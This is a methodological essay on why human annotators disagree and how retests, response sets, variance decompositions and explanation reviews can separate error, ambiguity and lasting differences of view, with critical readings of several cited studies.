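The estimate depends heavily on the assumed accuracy. For a 60/40 vote, it is 60% if annotators never err, 67% if they are right 80% of the time, and 100% if they are right 60% of the time. In the last case, error accounts for the whole split. More items of the same kind don't necessarily help, because annotators who are right 70% of the time about unambiguous items produce the same pattern as flawless annotators whose items each yield their usual label 70% of the time.

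The researchers built both versions of three existing models, including Dawid–Skene and GLAD, and tested them on seven datasets with expert answers. The new version chose the expert's label more often in 13 of 21 comparisons and did better in 18 on log loss, which penalises a model for giving the expert's label a low probability. But the new version needs enough labels per item. On the photographs of smiles, the new version of GLAD did worse than the original with three labels per photograph and generally better with more.

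These gains don't show that the items had several correct answers, because one dataset asked people to estimate the prices of household goods, which are facts. On that dataset, the new version of Dawid–Skene reduced the log loss from 80.4 to 3.1, which is still worse than the 1 that comes from giving every label an equal probability. The original model had given high probability to wrong labels, and spreading the probability across labels reduced the penalty for those mistakes. Like Li and colleagues' model, the new version can't represent two groups that each hold firmly to a different answer.

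### Separating subjectivity from difficulty

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing*, let the correct answer depend on the annotator. Their model draws each annotator's correct answer based on the annotator's preferences and the item's features. The probability that the annotator reports this answer follows the one-parameter item-response model, so it rises with the annotator's expertise and falls with the item's difficulty. An item is more subjective when the expected number of distinct correct answers among annotators is higher.

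Jin and colleagues acknowledge that either step alone could explain why answers to a question vary. They therefore assume that annotators share a small number of preferences, so that a difference counts as subjective only if it forms a pattern across people. The result still depends on the priors for expertise and difficulty. If those priors imply that people are usually right, the model needs more distinct correct answers to explain the same disagreements.

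Jin and colleagues chose the number of preferences by predicting labels they had left out of the fitting. One preference worked best on four tasks they considered objective, such as identifying dog breeds. Two worked best on ten tasks they considered partly subjective, but these included finding photographs that showed a sky, a building or a computer. A second preference raised accuracy on the sky task from 88.9% to 89.6%, about the same gain as on the task of judging whether a picture showed a fashion item. The model also sorted the sky task's annotators into three clusters.

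As a further check, five students ranked 60 images for difficulty and for subjectivity, and their rankings generally matched the model's. This is some evidence that the model can separate difficulty from subjectivity, though 60 images is a small test. The distinction is hard to draw for one photograph, of a sky seen from another world. The model rated it as difficult but not very subjective, and Jin and colleagues agree because they think experts would recognise it as a sky. But whether it shows a sky also depends on what people mean by "sky".

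### Asking for every label an annotator could defend

A more direct approach is to change what annotators are asked to report. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which one person may consider several ratings reasonable. A standard form makes that person choose one, while a response set lets them select all that they consider reasonable.

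Response sets separate ambiguity from the other processes that could have produced the 60/40 vote on whether a comment is insulting:

| Process | Yes only | No only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, two standards or forty people pressing "no" | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Two readings, and everyone notices both | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Two readings, and three in ten people notice both | 42 | 28 | 30 |

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, proves that forced choices generally can't recover this information, even if nobody makes a mistake. For example, 20 people who accept only "yes" and 80 who accept both labels and choose by coin toss will also vote 60 to 40 on average. The exception is a form with an option for every possible response set. A yes/no question meets this condition if it adds a "maybe" option, with instructions to choose it whenever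 both answers are reasonable.

People can leave out a label they would accept on reflection, so a low number of "both" answers doesn't rule out ambiguity. A high number doesn't prove ambiguity either, because someone with a strict standard might always call the comment insulting but still select both labels if they think a more lenient person's answer is reasonable. To avoid this, the form could ask annotators separately which labels they would choose and which they would accept from others.

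Guerdan and colleagues constructed response sets from existing toxicity ratings instead of collecting them from people. They varied the assumed share of annotators who hadn't chosen "toxic" but would also have accepted it, then used the response sets to evaluate five language models as substitutes for human annotators. When the assumed share was 30%, the model that best matched the majority labels made the same decision as the response sets on 55% of comments, while the model that best matched the response sets did so on 84%. Information about which other labels annotators would accept can therefore change which model looks best, but the study doesn't show how often real annotators would accept more than one.

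### Rewriting the item

If a split comes from ambiguity, removing the ambiguity should remove the split. But the ambiguity may be in the label rather than the item. If people disagree about what "insulting" covers, for example, a clearer comment won't help. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) distinguishes ambiguous data from ambiguous labels, and both from differences in perspective.

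Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether context reduces disagreement. For 300 pairs of related words, they showed annotators either the words alone, two sentences containing them, or a full paragraph followed by a sentence. Disagreement increased with context, as the average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The advantage of the mixture model over a single normal distribution also rose, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs, though sentences and paragraphs didn't differ significantly.

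Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call these results preliminary because longer texts take more effort to read. They argue that random noise from tired annotators would widen the spread of ratings without adding peaks. That is true of random clicking, but not of every shortcut. In one example, people who saw only the words mostly agreed that boating neither implies nor rules out picnicking. Among people who were shown a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, a larger group answered closer to "false" and a smaller one answered near neutral, as people who skipped the paragraph would also have done.

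The experiment added general context, which can introduce new ambiguities as well as remove old ones. A more specific test would rewrite a comment in two ways, each allowing only one of the original readings. Researchers would keep the two versions equal in length and assign annotators to them at random. If the original split came from ambiguity, nearly everyone should call one version insulting and the other friendly, whereas both versions should still divide people if the split came from annotators applying two different standards.

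The second prediction holds only if rewriting doesn't change how offensive the comment is. Suppose the original is the earlier comment with an offensiveness of 3.4, which people with a threshold of 3 flag and people with a threshold of 4 don't. If one rewritten version is at 2.5 and the other at 4.5, nobody will flag the first and everyone will flag the second, just as if the original had been ambiguous. Researchers can check whether it was ambiguous by asking people what the original means before asking whether it is insulting. If those who say yes and those who say no describe the same meaning, different readings probably don't explain the split.

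## Asking the same annotator twice

Researchers can also ask the same annotators about the same item twice, but few datasets include these repeats. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 natural language processing papers and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

### The four parts of a rating

Suppose annotators rate items on a scale. We can write annotator $i$'s rating of item $j$ on occasion $t$ as the sum of four parts:

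$$x_{ijt}=b_j+a_i+c_{ij}+e_{ijt}$$

Here $b_j$ is the item's average rating among all annotators, and $a_i$ is how far this annotator's ratings tend to lie above or below other people's. The term $c_{ij}$ is the annotator's lasting response to this item, beyond what the averages predict, and $e_{ijt}$ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

If every annotator rates each item once, averages give estimates of $b_j$ and $a_i$, but $c_{ij}$ and $e_{ijt}$ can't be separated. For example, an annotator who usually rates one point higher than other people would be expected to give a 4 to an item with an average rating of 3. If that annotator gives it a 6, the extra two points could come from a lasting taste for the item or a passing mood.

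When the annotator rates the item again, the first three parts stay the same, so the difference between the two ratings is $e_{ij1}-e_{ij2}$. Half the average squared difference estimates the variance of $e$. Subtracting this from the variance of $c+e$ leaves the variance of $c$.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used this design with 95 women, who rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale and did so again a week later. About half of the women gave their own opinion, and the rest estimated how much people in general would like each picture. The variance of the ratings divides as follows:

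| Part | Artworks, own opinion | Artworks, others' opinion | Faces, own opinion | Faces, others' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 15.9% | 17.9% | 44.7% | 50.7% |
| Annotator | 13.2% | 10.8% | 9.9% | 6.1% |
| Annotator by item | 46.5% | 38.2% | 25.7% | 19.2% |
| Occasion | 24.4% | 33.2% | 19.7% | 24.0% |

Leder and colleagues call the item part shared taste and the annotator-by-item part private taste. For the women who gave their own opinions, private taste made up 74% of the two combined for artworks and 36% for faces. If the researchers had stopped after one session and counted everything left over as private taste, they would have included variation that didn't last a week, and the figures would have been about 81% and 50%.

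How much people in general like a picture is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer. Among the women who estimated other people's opinions of artworks, the annotator-by-item part was still 38% of the variance. They had lasting disagreements about a matter of fact, perhaps because they couldn't set aside their own taste or had different beliefs about other people's. A large annotator-by-item part therefore doesn't by itself show that several answers are legitimate.

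The same model explains why people's agreement with themselves limits their agreement with each other. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports that when people rated how masculine or feminine faces looked, the average correlation was 0.87 between one person's two ratings and 0.79 between two people's. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Dividing the second correlation in each pair by the first gives roughly the share of lasting variation that people have in common, which is 91% for gender and 60% for dominance.

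These shares leave out the passing variation, which can be large. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, private taste accounted for 59% to 75% of the lasting variation, depending on the kind of voice. But the average correlation between a person's first and second ratings was only 0.49. Individual correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.78, and a correlation near zero is little evidence of any taste.

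### Switching rates for yes/no labels

With yes/no labels, we can get the same information by counting how often people change their answers. Let $p$ be one annotator's own probability of saying yes to an item, and let $m$ be the average of $p$ over all annotators. If the annotator answers twice, without remembering the first answer or changing their view, the two answers differ with probability $p(1-p)+(1-p)p$, or $2p(1-p)$. The average over annotators is

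$$E[2p(1-p)]=2m-2E[p^2]$$

Two different people, picked at random, disagree with probability

$$2m(1-m)=2m-2m^2$$

The gap between the two rates is

$$2\left(E[p^2]-m^2\right)=2\operatorname{Var}(p)$$

So if people disagree with each other no more often than they disagree with themselves, they all have the same probability of saying yes. Any lasting difference between people makes the gap positive. For the hundred annotators who split 60 to 40 over whether a comment is insulting, the rates are:

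| Process | Probability of saying yes | Same person switches | Two people differ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: error | 0.6 for everyone | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| B: two standards | 1 for sixty, 0 for forty | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| C: two readings | 0.6 for everyone | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| D: forty press "no" | 1 for sixty, 0 for forty | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Half are novices whom the comment fools 80% of the time | 1 for fifty, 0.2 for fifty | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

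Repeat labels on a single comment are enough to separate A and C from B and D, but not to separate error from ambiguity, or a settled standard from the habit of pressing "no". In the last row, the comment has one correct answer, yet two thirds of the disagreement between people is lasting because the novices are consistently worse at seeing that answer.

Two answers per person also give only the mean and variance of $p$, and very different groups can share both. Suppose two thirds of people have fixed answers, split 60 to 40, and the remaining third say yes with probability 0.6 each time. The switching rate is 0.16 and the gap 0.32, the same as in the group with novices. A third answer would help slightly to distinguish the groups, since 50% of the group with novices would say yes all three times, compared with 47% of the other group.

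With more than two labels, the gap is the sum of the variances of each label's probability, so we can apply the calculation to all four tasks that Abercrombie and colleagues gave to 16 annotators. Each task had 50 items, which the researchers chose because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. The same 16 people labelled everything again two weeks later.

| Task | Same person switches | Two people differ | Gap | Gap as a share of disagreement between people |
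|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 25.6% | 31.7% | 6.1 points | 19% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 30.8% | 36.4% | 5.6 points | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 27.4% | 41.4% | 14.0 points | 34% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 19.5% | 23.8% | 4.3 points | 18% |

Most of the disagreement was of a kind that a single annotator also shows when asked twice. The lasting share was about the same for offensive language as for a grammar question, and it was highest for the question of whether one sentence follows from another. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected the two social tasks, offence and sentiment, to be more subjective than the two linguistic ones, but they report that the results didn't confirm this.

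### What steady and unsteady answers can mean

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed considering annotators' agreement with themselves alongside their agreement with each other. If annotators agree with themselves but not with each other, the item is probably subjective. If they agree with neither themselves nor each other, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor. To test this, the team had two trained researchers classify the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The classifications had no significant relation to the two agreement rates. This is weak evidence against the proposal, because the researchers agreed poorly with each other and on one task hardly more than by chance.

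The proposal is also doubtful in principle. Chew and colleagues give the example of two annotators who both believe that sarcasm is offensive and who see the remark "Whatever you say, boss" twice. One calls it offensive both times, while the other misses the sarcasm and calls it inoffensive both times. Their answers are as consistent as those of two people with different standards, but the second annotator would reject both labels on review. Asking people whether they stand by an answer, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, can therefore reveal a repeated mistake that asking the same question again would miss.

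Annotators can also disagree consistently because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Both could repeat their choices perfectly, and their disagreement would still come from an unclear instruction. Asking them the same question a third or fourth time would not reveal this.

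Unsteady answers also have several possible explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly correlated over time. This suggests that many people had no opinion and answered anyway. But someone who chooses one response over another 75% of the time may have a real, weak preference, and their two answers will differ 37.5% of the time. An annotator who sees both meanings of a comment will also switch. A high switching rate is a good reason not to treat a single answer as someone's settled view, but it doesn't show that the answer was a mistake.

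### The disagreement deconvolution

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) was an influential paper that used repeated labels to re-score AI classifiers, such as those that detect toxic comments, against each person's stable opinion instead of the usual majority labels. It defines an annotator's primary label as the one the person would give most often if they labelled the item attentively many times, with no memory of earlier answers.

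For yes/no labels, the method has four steps:

1. Find the rate $r$ at which people switch when they label an item twice.
2. Assume that everyone departs from their primary label with the same probability $f$. Then $r=2f(1-f)$, which gives $f=\tfrac12\left(1-\sqrt{1-2r}\right)$.
3. If a share $s$ of the labels are "yes", estimate the share of people whose primary label is "yes" as $(s-f)/(1-2f)$, setting negative values to zero.
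4. Draw labels at random from this corrected distribution and score the classifier against them.

The third step uses the correction from Fedorova and colleagues' model, with $1-f$ as the accuracy. Their estimate depended heavily on the assumed accuracy, which can be measured from repeated answers.

Few people label the same item twice, so Gordon and colleagues pooled items with similar votes. Their main example, Jigsaw, has 1.8 million online comments and about 100,000 repeated labels. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people switched their answer 29.1% of the time, so $f$ is about 0.176. Correcting for this turns a 60/40 vote into roughly 65/35. By this estimate, most annotators in the minority would keep their answer.

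A classifier built on a popular design scored 0.973 on Jigsaw against majority labels, but 0.726 against the estimated primary labels. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The share of toxic labels it caught also fell, from 83% to 50%.

Gordon and colleagues also tested a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer. It would be perfect by the usual standard, so its scores show how much disagreement alone lowers measured performance.

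| Task | Score against individual labels | Score against primary labels | Source of $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ranking score) | 0.697 | 0.734 | Repeated labels |
| Adult content on web pages (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% | Repeated labels |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% | Predictions from similar annotators |
| Meaning of a word in context (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% | Predictions from similar annotators |
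| Objects in photographs (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% | Predictions from similar annotators |

For toxic comments, most of the drop from a perfect score comes from testing against individual annotators instead of the majority, and removing the estimated noise recovers only a little of it. The study is therefore good evidence that majority labels hide a lot of disagreement, and that much of it is lasting. It doesn't show whether the disagreement is legitimate, as the four processes behind the 60/40 vote illustrate. For A and C, the method assigns everyone the primary label "yes", which is right for A, but in C each person could defend either label. For B and D, it leaves the vote at 60/40, so it counts forty button-pressers as people with an opinion. The definition of a primary label requires annotators to pay attention, but the method can't check whether they did.

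Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator might accept a label other than their primary one. They also warn that the correction may not reduce noise if some people switch more than others. In the example with the fifty novices, the novices usually say "no", so half of the primary labels are "yes". The method would estimate 62% "yes", which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%.

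The correction helped only partly on real data. In Jigsaw, one person had labelled the same comment at least three times in 2,662 cases, and Gordon and colleagues took the person's most common answer as the primary label. The correction moved the measured accuracy 27% of the way towards the accuracy calculated from these labels, and the ranking score 36% of the way towards the score calculated from them.

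Three of the datasets had no repeated labels, so Gordon and colleagues predicted each person's labels from those of people who answered similarly and treated the prediction errors as noise. This method would make someone with a steady but unusual view look inconsistent. On the adult-content task, where both methods were possible, it gave an average $f$ of 0.226, about four times the 0.054 from repeated labels.

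Later researchers have used parts of the idea for other purposes. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates how much of an emotion classifier's error even the best classifier couldn't avoid. It uses each annotator's labels on many items, without repeats, to estimate how often they answer at random. On one dataset, estimates of the unavoidable share of the error ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the estimation method, and only a lower bound of about 33% passed all the checks. The model assumes that all annotators have the same distribution of sincere labels for an item, so it doesn't separate lasting differences between annotators from passing ones. Some of the error that looks unavoidable might disappear if the classifier were given the annotator's identity.

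*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that scores annotators by combining their agreement with themselves and with others. If the score depends only on self-agreement, annotators who give every item the same label get perfect scores. The more weight agreement with others has, the more the score penalises annotators who consistently hold a minority view.

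### When to ask again

If the second question comes too soon, people may repeat an answer they remember. If a quarter of the annotators in process A do this, the switching rate falls from 0.48 to 0.36, which creates a gap of 0.12 even though nobody has a lasting view. After a long delay, people may have changed their minds, and a view that was settled at the time will look like noise.

There is no standard interval between an annotator's original and repeat labels. In the papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, it ranged from a few minutes to a year, and most repeats took place in the same session as the original labels. More than a quarter of the papers didn't give enough information to determine the interval. Two of the papers compared intervals, one between a few minutes and a few days and the other between a week and a month. Both found that annotators became less consistent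 as the interval grew. Their memory may have faded, or their opinions may have changed.

A third round can help distinguish these explanations. Someone whose answers vary at random will often go back to their first answer. In process A, half of those who switch between the first two rounds would switch back in the third. Someone who has changed their mind should keep the new answer.

If everyone's opinion moves in the same direction, people can agree with each other more than with their earlier selves. Abercrombie and colleagues mention public movements such as #MeToo as a possible cause. Researchers can allow for such shifts by comparing one person's first answer with another person's second answer. A shift that affects everyone equally then raises disagreement both between people and within the same person, and the gap between the two rates is twice the covariance between people's probabilities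 of saying yes in the two rounds.

Changes within one person can also be systematic. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared an expert reader's labels for three Sumerian myths across rounds months apart. The reader divided the texts in much the same places each time but labeled the segments differently. The labels followed much the same sequence in each round but started one step apart. A method that assumes random departures from a primary label would count this mostly systematic change as a great deal of noise.

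Changing how an item is presented the second time can reveal an annotator's fixed habits. For example, researchers can swap the positions of two responses being compared. An annotator who always picks the response on the left will then switch responses, while one with a real preference will pick the same response again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and saw some pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. This result is encouraging, but the test is not very strict, since two random ratings would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. Even a change from 3 to 4 would reverse a yes/no label if the threshold lay between them.

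*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that repeats take time and money. It also cites a warning from Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard text on reliability, that a longer task can make people more careless, distracted and tired. If a fifth of the annotators in process B clicked at random in the second round, the gap would fall from 0.48 to 0.38. Keeping the second session short and mixing the repeats with new items should limit this problem and make the repeats harder to recognise.

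### How many repeats

The gap is a difference between two estimated rates, so it can be very uncertain. If $N$ people answer one yes/no question twice and have no lasting differences, the standard error of the gap is about

$$\frac{2m(1-m)}{\sqrt{N-1}}$$

For a 60/40 vote, this is 0.11 with 20 people and 0.05 with 100. A gap of 0.2 from 20 people could therefore easily be chance, even though it would account for two fifths of their disagreement.

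An average over many items needs far fewer people. If the errors on different items are independent, the standard error falls with the square root of the number of items. With 500 repeated labels, the standard error is about 0.024 if five people each repeat 100 such items, and 0.022 if 20 people each repeat 25. Spreading the repeats over many items is fine for describing a dataset, but finding out whether people have lasting views about a particular comment requires many people to judge that comment twice. For the tasks that Abercrombie and colleagues used, the same calculation gives a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points, so the 14-point gap for sentence pairs is clear, but the differences among the other three tasks could be due to chance.

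Researchers should also choose the items to repeat at random, or at least before they see the first answers. If they repeat only the items with the closest votes, some of those votes will have been close by luck, and the first round will overstate how much people disagree on those items.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest that was too small to settle much. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. A rough 95% interval is 57% to 77%, but it should be wider because the comparisons came from only ten people. Strong preferences were repeated more often (34 of 46) than slight ones (17 of 29), so the researchers tested their models only on strong preferences. With so few comparisons, however, a difference this large would often arise by chance.

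The participants also judged responses to their own questions, based on their personal information. Nobody else judged the same pairs in the same circumstances, so we can't compare the 32% of choices that didn't repeat with a rate of disagreement between people. To estimate the gap between those two rates, researchers need several people to judge the same item, and at least some of them to judge it twice.

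## What studies of re-judged labels have found

In *VariErr*, four annotators explained their labels, then reviewed their own and one another's. These judgements are unusually detailed data on which answers people would defend.

### Which labels people defend

Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators, who were students of computational linguistics and one of the researchers, label pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When the annotators reviewed the 1,933 explanations they had written for their labels, they accepted 89% of their own, and at least two of the other three annotators accepted 83%.

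The *VariErr* annotators often stood by labels that few other people chose. A hundred crowd workers had labelled the same pairs for an earlier dataset, so we can use their votes to look for mistakes among the 878 labels, starting with those that the fewest workers chose. The *VariErr* annotators withdrew 35 of the first 100 labels on that list, compared with about 15 expected in a random 100. The other 65 still had support from someone who had given them. When the labels were ranked instead by the verdicts of the other three annotators, who had read the explanations, the first 100 included 47 withdrawn labels.

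The withdrawal rate also depended on the label. People withdrew 25% of the "contradicts" labels and 20% of the "implies" labels, but only 6% of the "neither" labels. "Neither" is easy to defend because almost any sentence leaves something unsaid, so people may have kept it more for that reason than because they had chosen it carefully.

The four annotators disagreed about one pair of sentences. In the first, Tommy "brought the picture down with terrific force on his head", and in the second, Tommy hurt his head. Three annotators answered that the first implies the second, and one of them also answered "neither", because the head might belong to another man. All three later accepted all four of these explanations, so each accepted two different labels. The fourth annotator answered "contradicts", on the grounds that Tommy wasn't hurt, but later rejected all five explanations, including their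 own.

### Who accepts whose explanations

Chew and colleagues used these judgements to ask whether the annotators share one truth or have individual truths. They modelled the log-odds that judge $k$ accepts annotator $i$'s explanation for item $j$ as

$$\alpha+u_i+v_k+w_j+z_{ik}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the typical acceptance rate, about 91%, and the other four terms vary. The more a term varies, the more it matters.

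| Term | Estimated variance | What a large variance would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Item, $w_j$ | 0.94 | Everyone accepts fewer explanations for some items |
| Judge, $v_k$ | 1.16 | Some judges are stricter than others |
| Labeller, $u_i$ | 0.02 | Some people's explanations convince everyone more |
| Labeller–judge pair, $z_{ik}$ | 0.23 | Particular people accept each other's explanations unusually often or rarely |

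Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but their criterion doesn't support this. They write that if annotators have individual truths, the labeller and pair variances should be much larger than the item variance. Here the item variance is four times the pair variance and 47 times the labeller variance.

They also treat a high judge variance as a sign of individual truths, and the judge variance is the largest of the four. But it measures how much judges differ in how readily they accept explanations in general. According to the model, a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average accepts 97% of explanations for a typical item, and a judge one standard deviation stricter than average accepts 76%. In the example with Tommy, one annotator accepted all five explanations, although together they supported all three labels. Such very lenient judging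 doesn't amount to a personal set of correct answers.

The pair variance is better evidence because it could come from people who reason alike. Its effect is modest, with acceptance at 94% for a pair one standard deviation above average and 86% for a pair one below. In four of the 16 pairs, the judge also wrote the explanations. If people favoured their own explanations, with two to three times the odds of accepting them, that alone would produce a pair variance of about 0.23. Refitting the model without these self-judgements would show how much of the variance remains.

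Four judges are also too few to estimate how much judges differ in strictness. Even if we knew each judge's strictness exactly, a 95% interval for the judge variance would run from about 0.4 to 16. The estimate of item variance is much more precise because it uses 500 items. It may be too low for the task in general, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew the items from a collection that left out pairs on which the original annotators had all agreed. Including those easy pairs would probably increase the item variance.

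### An ambiguity measure made from the labels

Chew and colleagues also tested whether ambiguous items produce more errors, using two definitions of error. Under the first, an annotator makes an error when their label differs from the consensus, the label whose explanations received the most acceptances. The odds of such an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items. Under the second, an annotator makes an error when they later reject their own explanation. The odds of this on ambiguous items were 0.68 times those on other items (95% interval 0.50 to 0.92). Chew and colleagues suggest that people found their own decisions on ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed.

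Both results follow partly from the definition of ambiguity, which counts an item as ambiguous if annotators accepted explanations for more than one label in the second round. Someone must have given the second label in the first round, so every ambiguous item contains at least one departure from the consensus. On any other item, a label can depart from the consensus only if nobody accepted its explanation, including the person who wrote it. We would therefore expect a large odds ratio whatever caused the disagreement.

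The definition also pushes the second odds ratio below one. Suppose three annotators answer "neither" and the fourth answers "contradicts". If the fourth stands by that answer, the item counts as ambiguous and has no self-rejection. If the fourth withdraws it and nobody else accepts it, the item counts as unambiguous and has one self-rejection. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their measure comes from the annotations and treat it as a description, not a cause. A better test would measure ambiguity independently, for example by asking other people to list the possible readings of each pair before anyone labels it.

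Annotators differed a lot in how often they rejected their own explanations. By the model's estimates, an annotator one standard deviation above average rejects about 21% of them, and an annotator one standard deviation below rejects 2%. Differences between items were close to zero. Chew and colleagues reasonably interpret this as stable individual tendencies. But a person who withdraws a fifth of their labels either made more mistakes in the first round or applied a stricter standard in the second, and neither is a lasting view about what the sentences mean.

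The study also estimates within-annotator noise without a retest. For its two "trials", it codes the same label as right or wrong twice, once with the annotator's later verdict on the explanation and once without it.

There is good evidence that items and judges differ, and weaker evidence that some annotators reason alike. Chew and colleagues describe the variation as layered and don't treat such pairings as proof of pluralism.

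### Answers without an opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotators have no reason for their answers, although asking them to defend an answer assumes that they do. Borrowing a term from survey research, they call an answer a non-attitude if the person has no opinion and responds only because the form requires it. They distinguish this from a constructed preference, which someone forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

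They looked for both in two datasets. The first, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, given during conversations. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the potential harm of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer to each.

Nobody rated a PluriHarms prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of prompts with similar meanings. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart, and found this in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%). But these comparisons involve only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies came from people who agreed with them about which prompt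 was more harmful and rated it more than 15 points higher.

The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are a fairer test. On these, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words. Across all annotators, the average rating was 80 for the first wording and 65 for the second. Many people apparently found the first wording more alarming, perhaps because they reacted to surface details, or because the two requests are less alike than the researchers thought.

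PRISM contains exact repeats, in which one person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person was shown the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" after typing "Hello", and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as failures of measurement (such as not reading the response), and 1 as a real opinion that hadn't settled.

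These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases partly by content, taking their own inability to imagine a stable preference about an exchange as a sign of a non-attitude. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. This is poor support for their broader claim that such problems are common in the value judgements that matter most for training AI systems.

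The ratings may also have been less arbitrary than they look, because PRISM's ratings come from conversations. A polite greeting might deserve a lower score in the middle of a conversation than at the start.

### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what happens to PluriHarms if researchers drop the less consistent annotators. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each theme where a person had rated at least five prompts, they calculated

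$$\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of the person's ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across random prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts within a theme also differ in how harmful they are. Li, Mire and colleagues created this variation deliberately by having a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and choosing the 150 prompts from those versions.

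Suppose two people rate six prompts about theft and six about office work. Two of the theft prompts ask for help with stealing, and the other four only mention it.

| Rule the person follows | Ratings of theft prompts | Ratings of office prompts | Ratio for theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of theft is harmful | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 10 for all six | 0 |
| Only help with stealing is harmful | 10, 10, 10, 10, 90, 90 | 10 for all six | 1.8 |

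Both people apply their rule perfectly, but the second looks erratic on this measure and is also more lenient, with an average rating of 23 compared with 50. This may help explain why the more consistent half of the annotators in the study gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and why the correlation between a person's inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements bias the ratings towards permissiveness, but steady people who draw finer distinctions could produce the same correlation.

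In a further model of the ratios, differences between themes account for about half of the variance that remains after adjusting for people's characteristics, and differences between people account for only 11%. This also suggests that the ratio depends more on which prompts a theme contains than on who rated them.

To measure the effect on majority labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, but this is hard to reconcile with their detailed results. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11 labels. The reported 18.6% matches the sum of these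 two changes.

PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts, so some labels would change no matter which half of the annotators researchers removed. The study doesn't compare its results with those from removing random halves. It shows that filtering annotators can change a dataset's labels, but not that the new labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such filtering improves models trained on the labels.

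The same doubt applies to filters based on true retests. One PRISM annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, and a thoughtful person might judge it differently on different days. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference and recommend interpreting such answers with caution, whereas they would exclude or downweight non-attitudes. A filter that uses only the scores can't distinguish the two. It would remove the annotator who noticed both sides, making the answer look less contested than it is.

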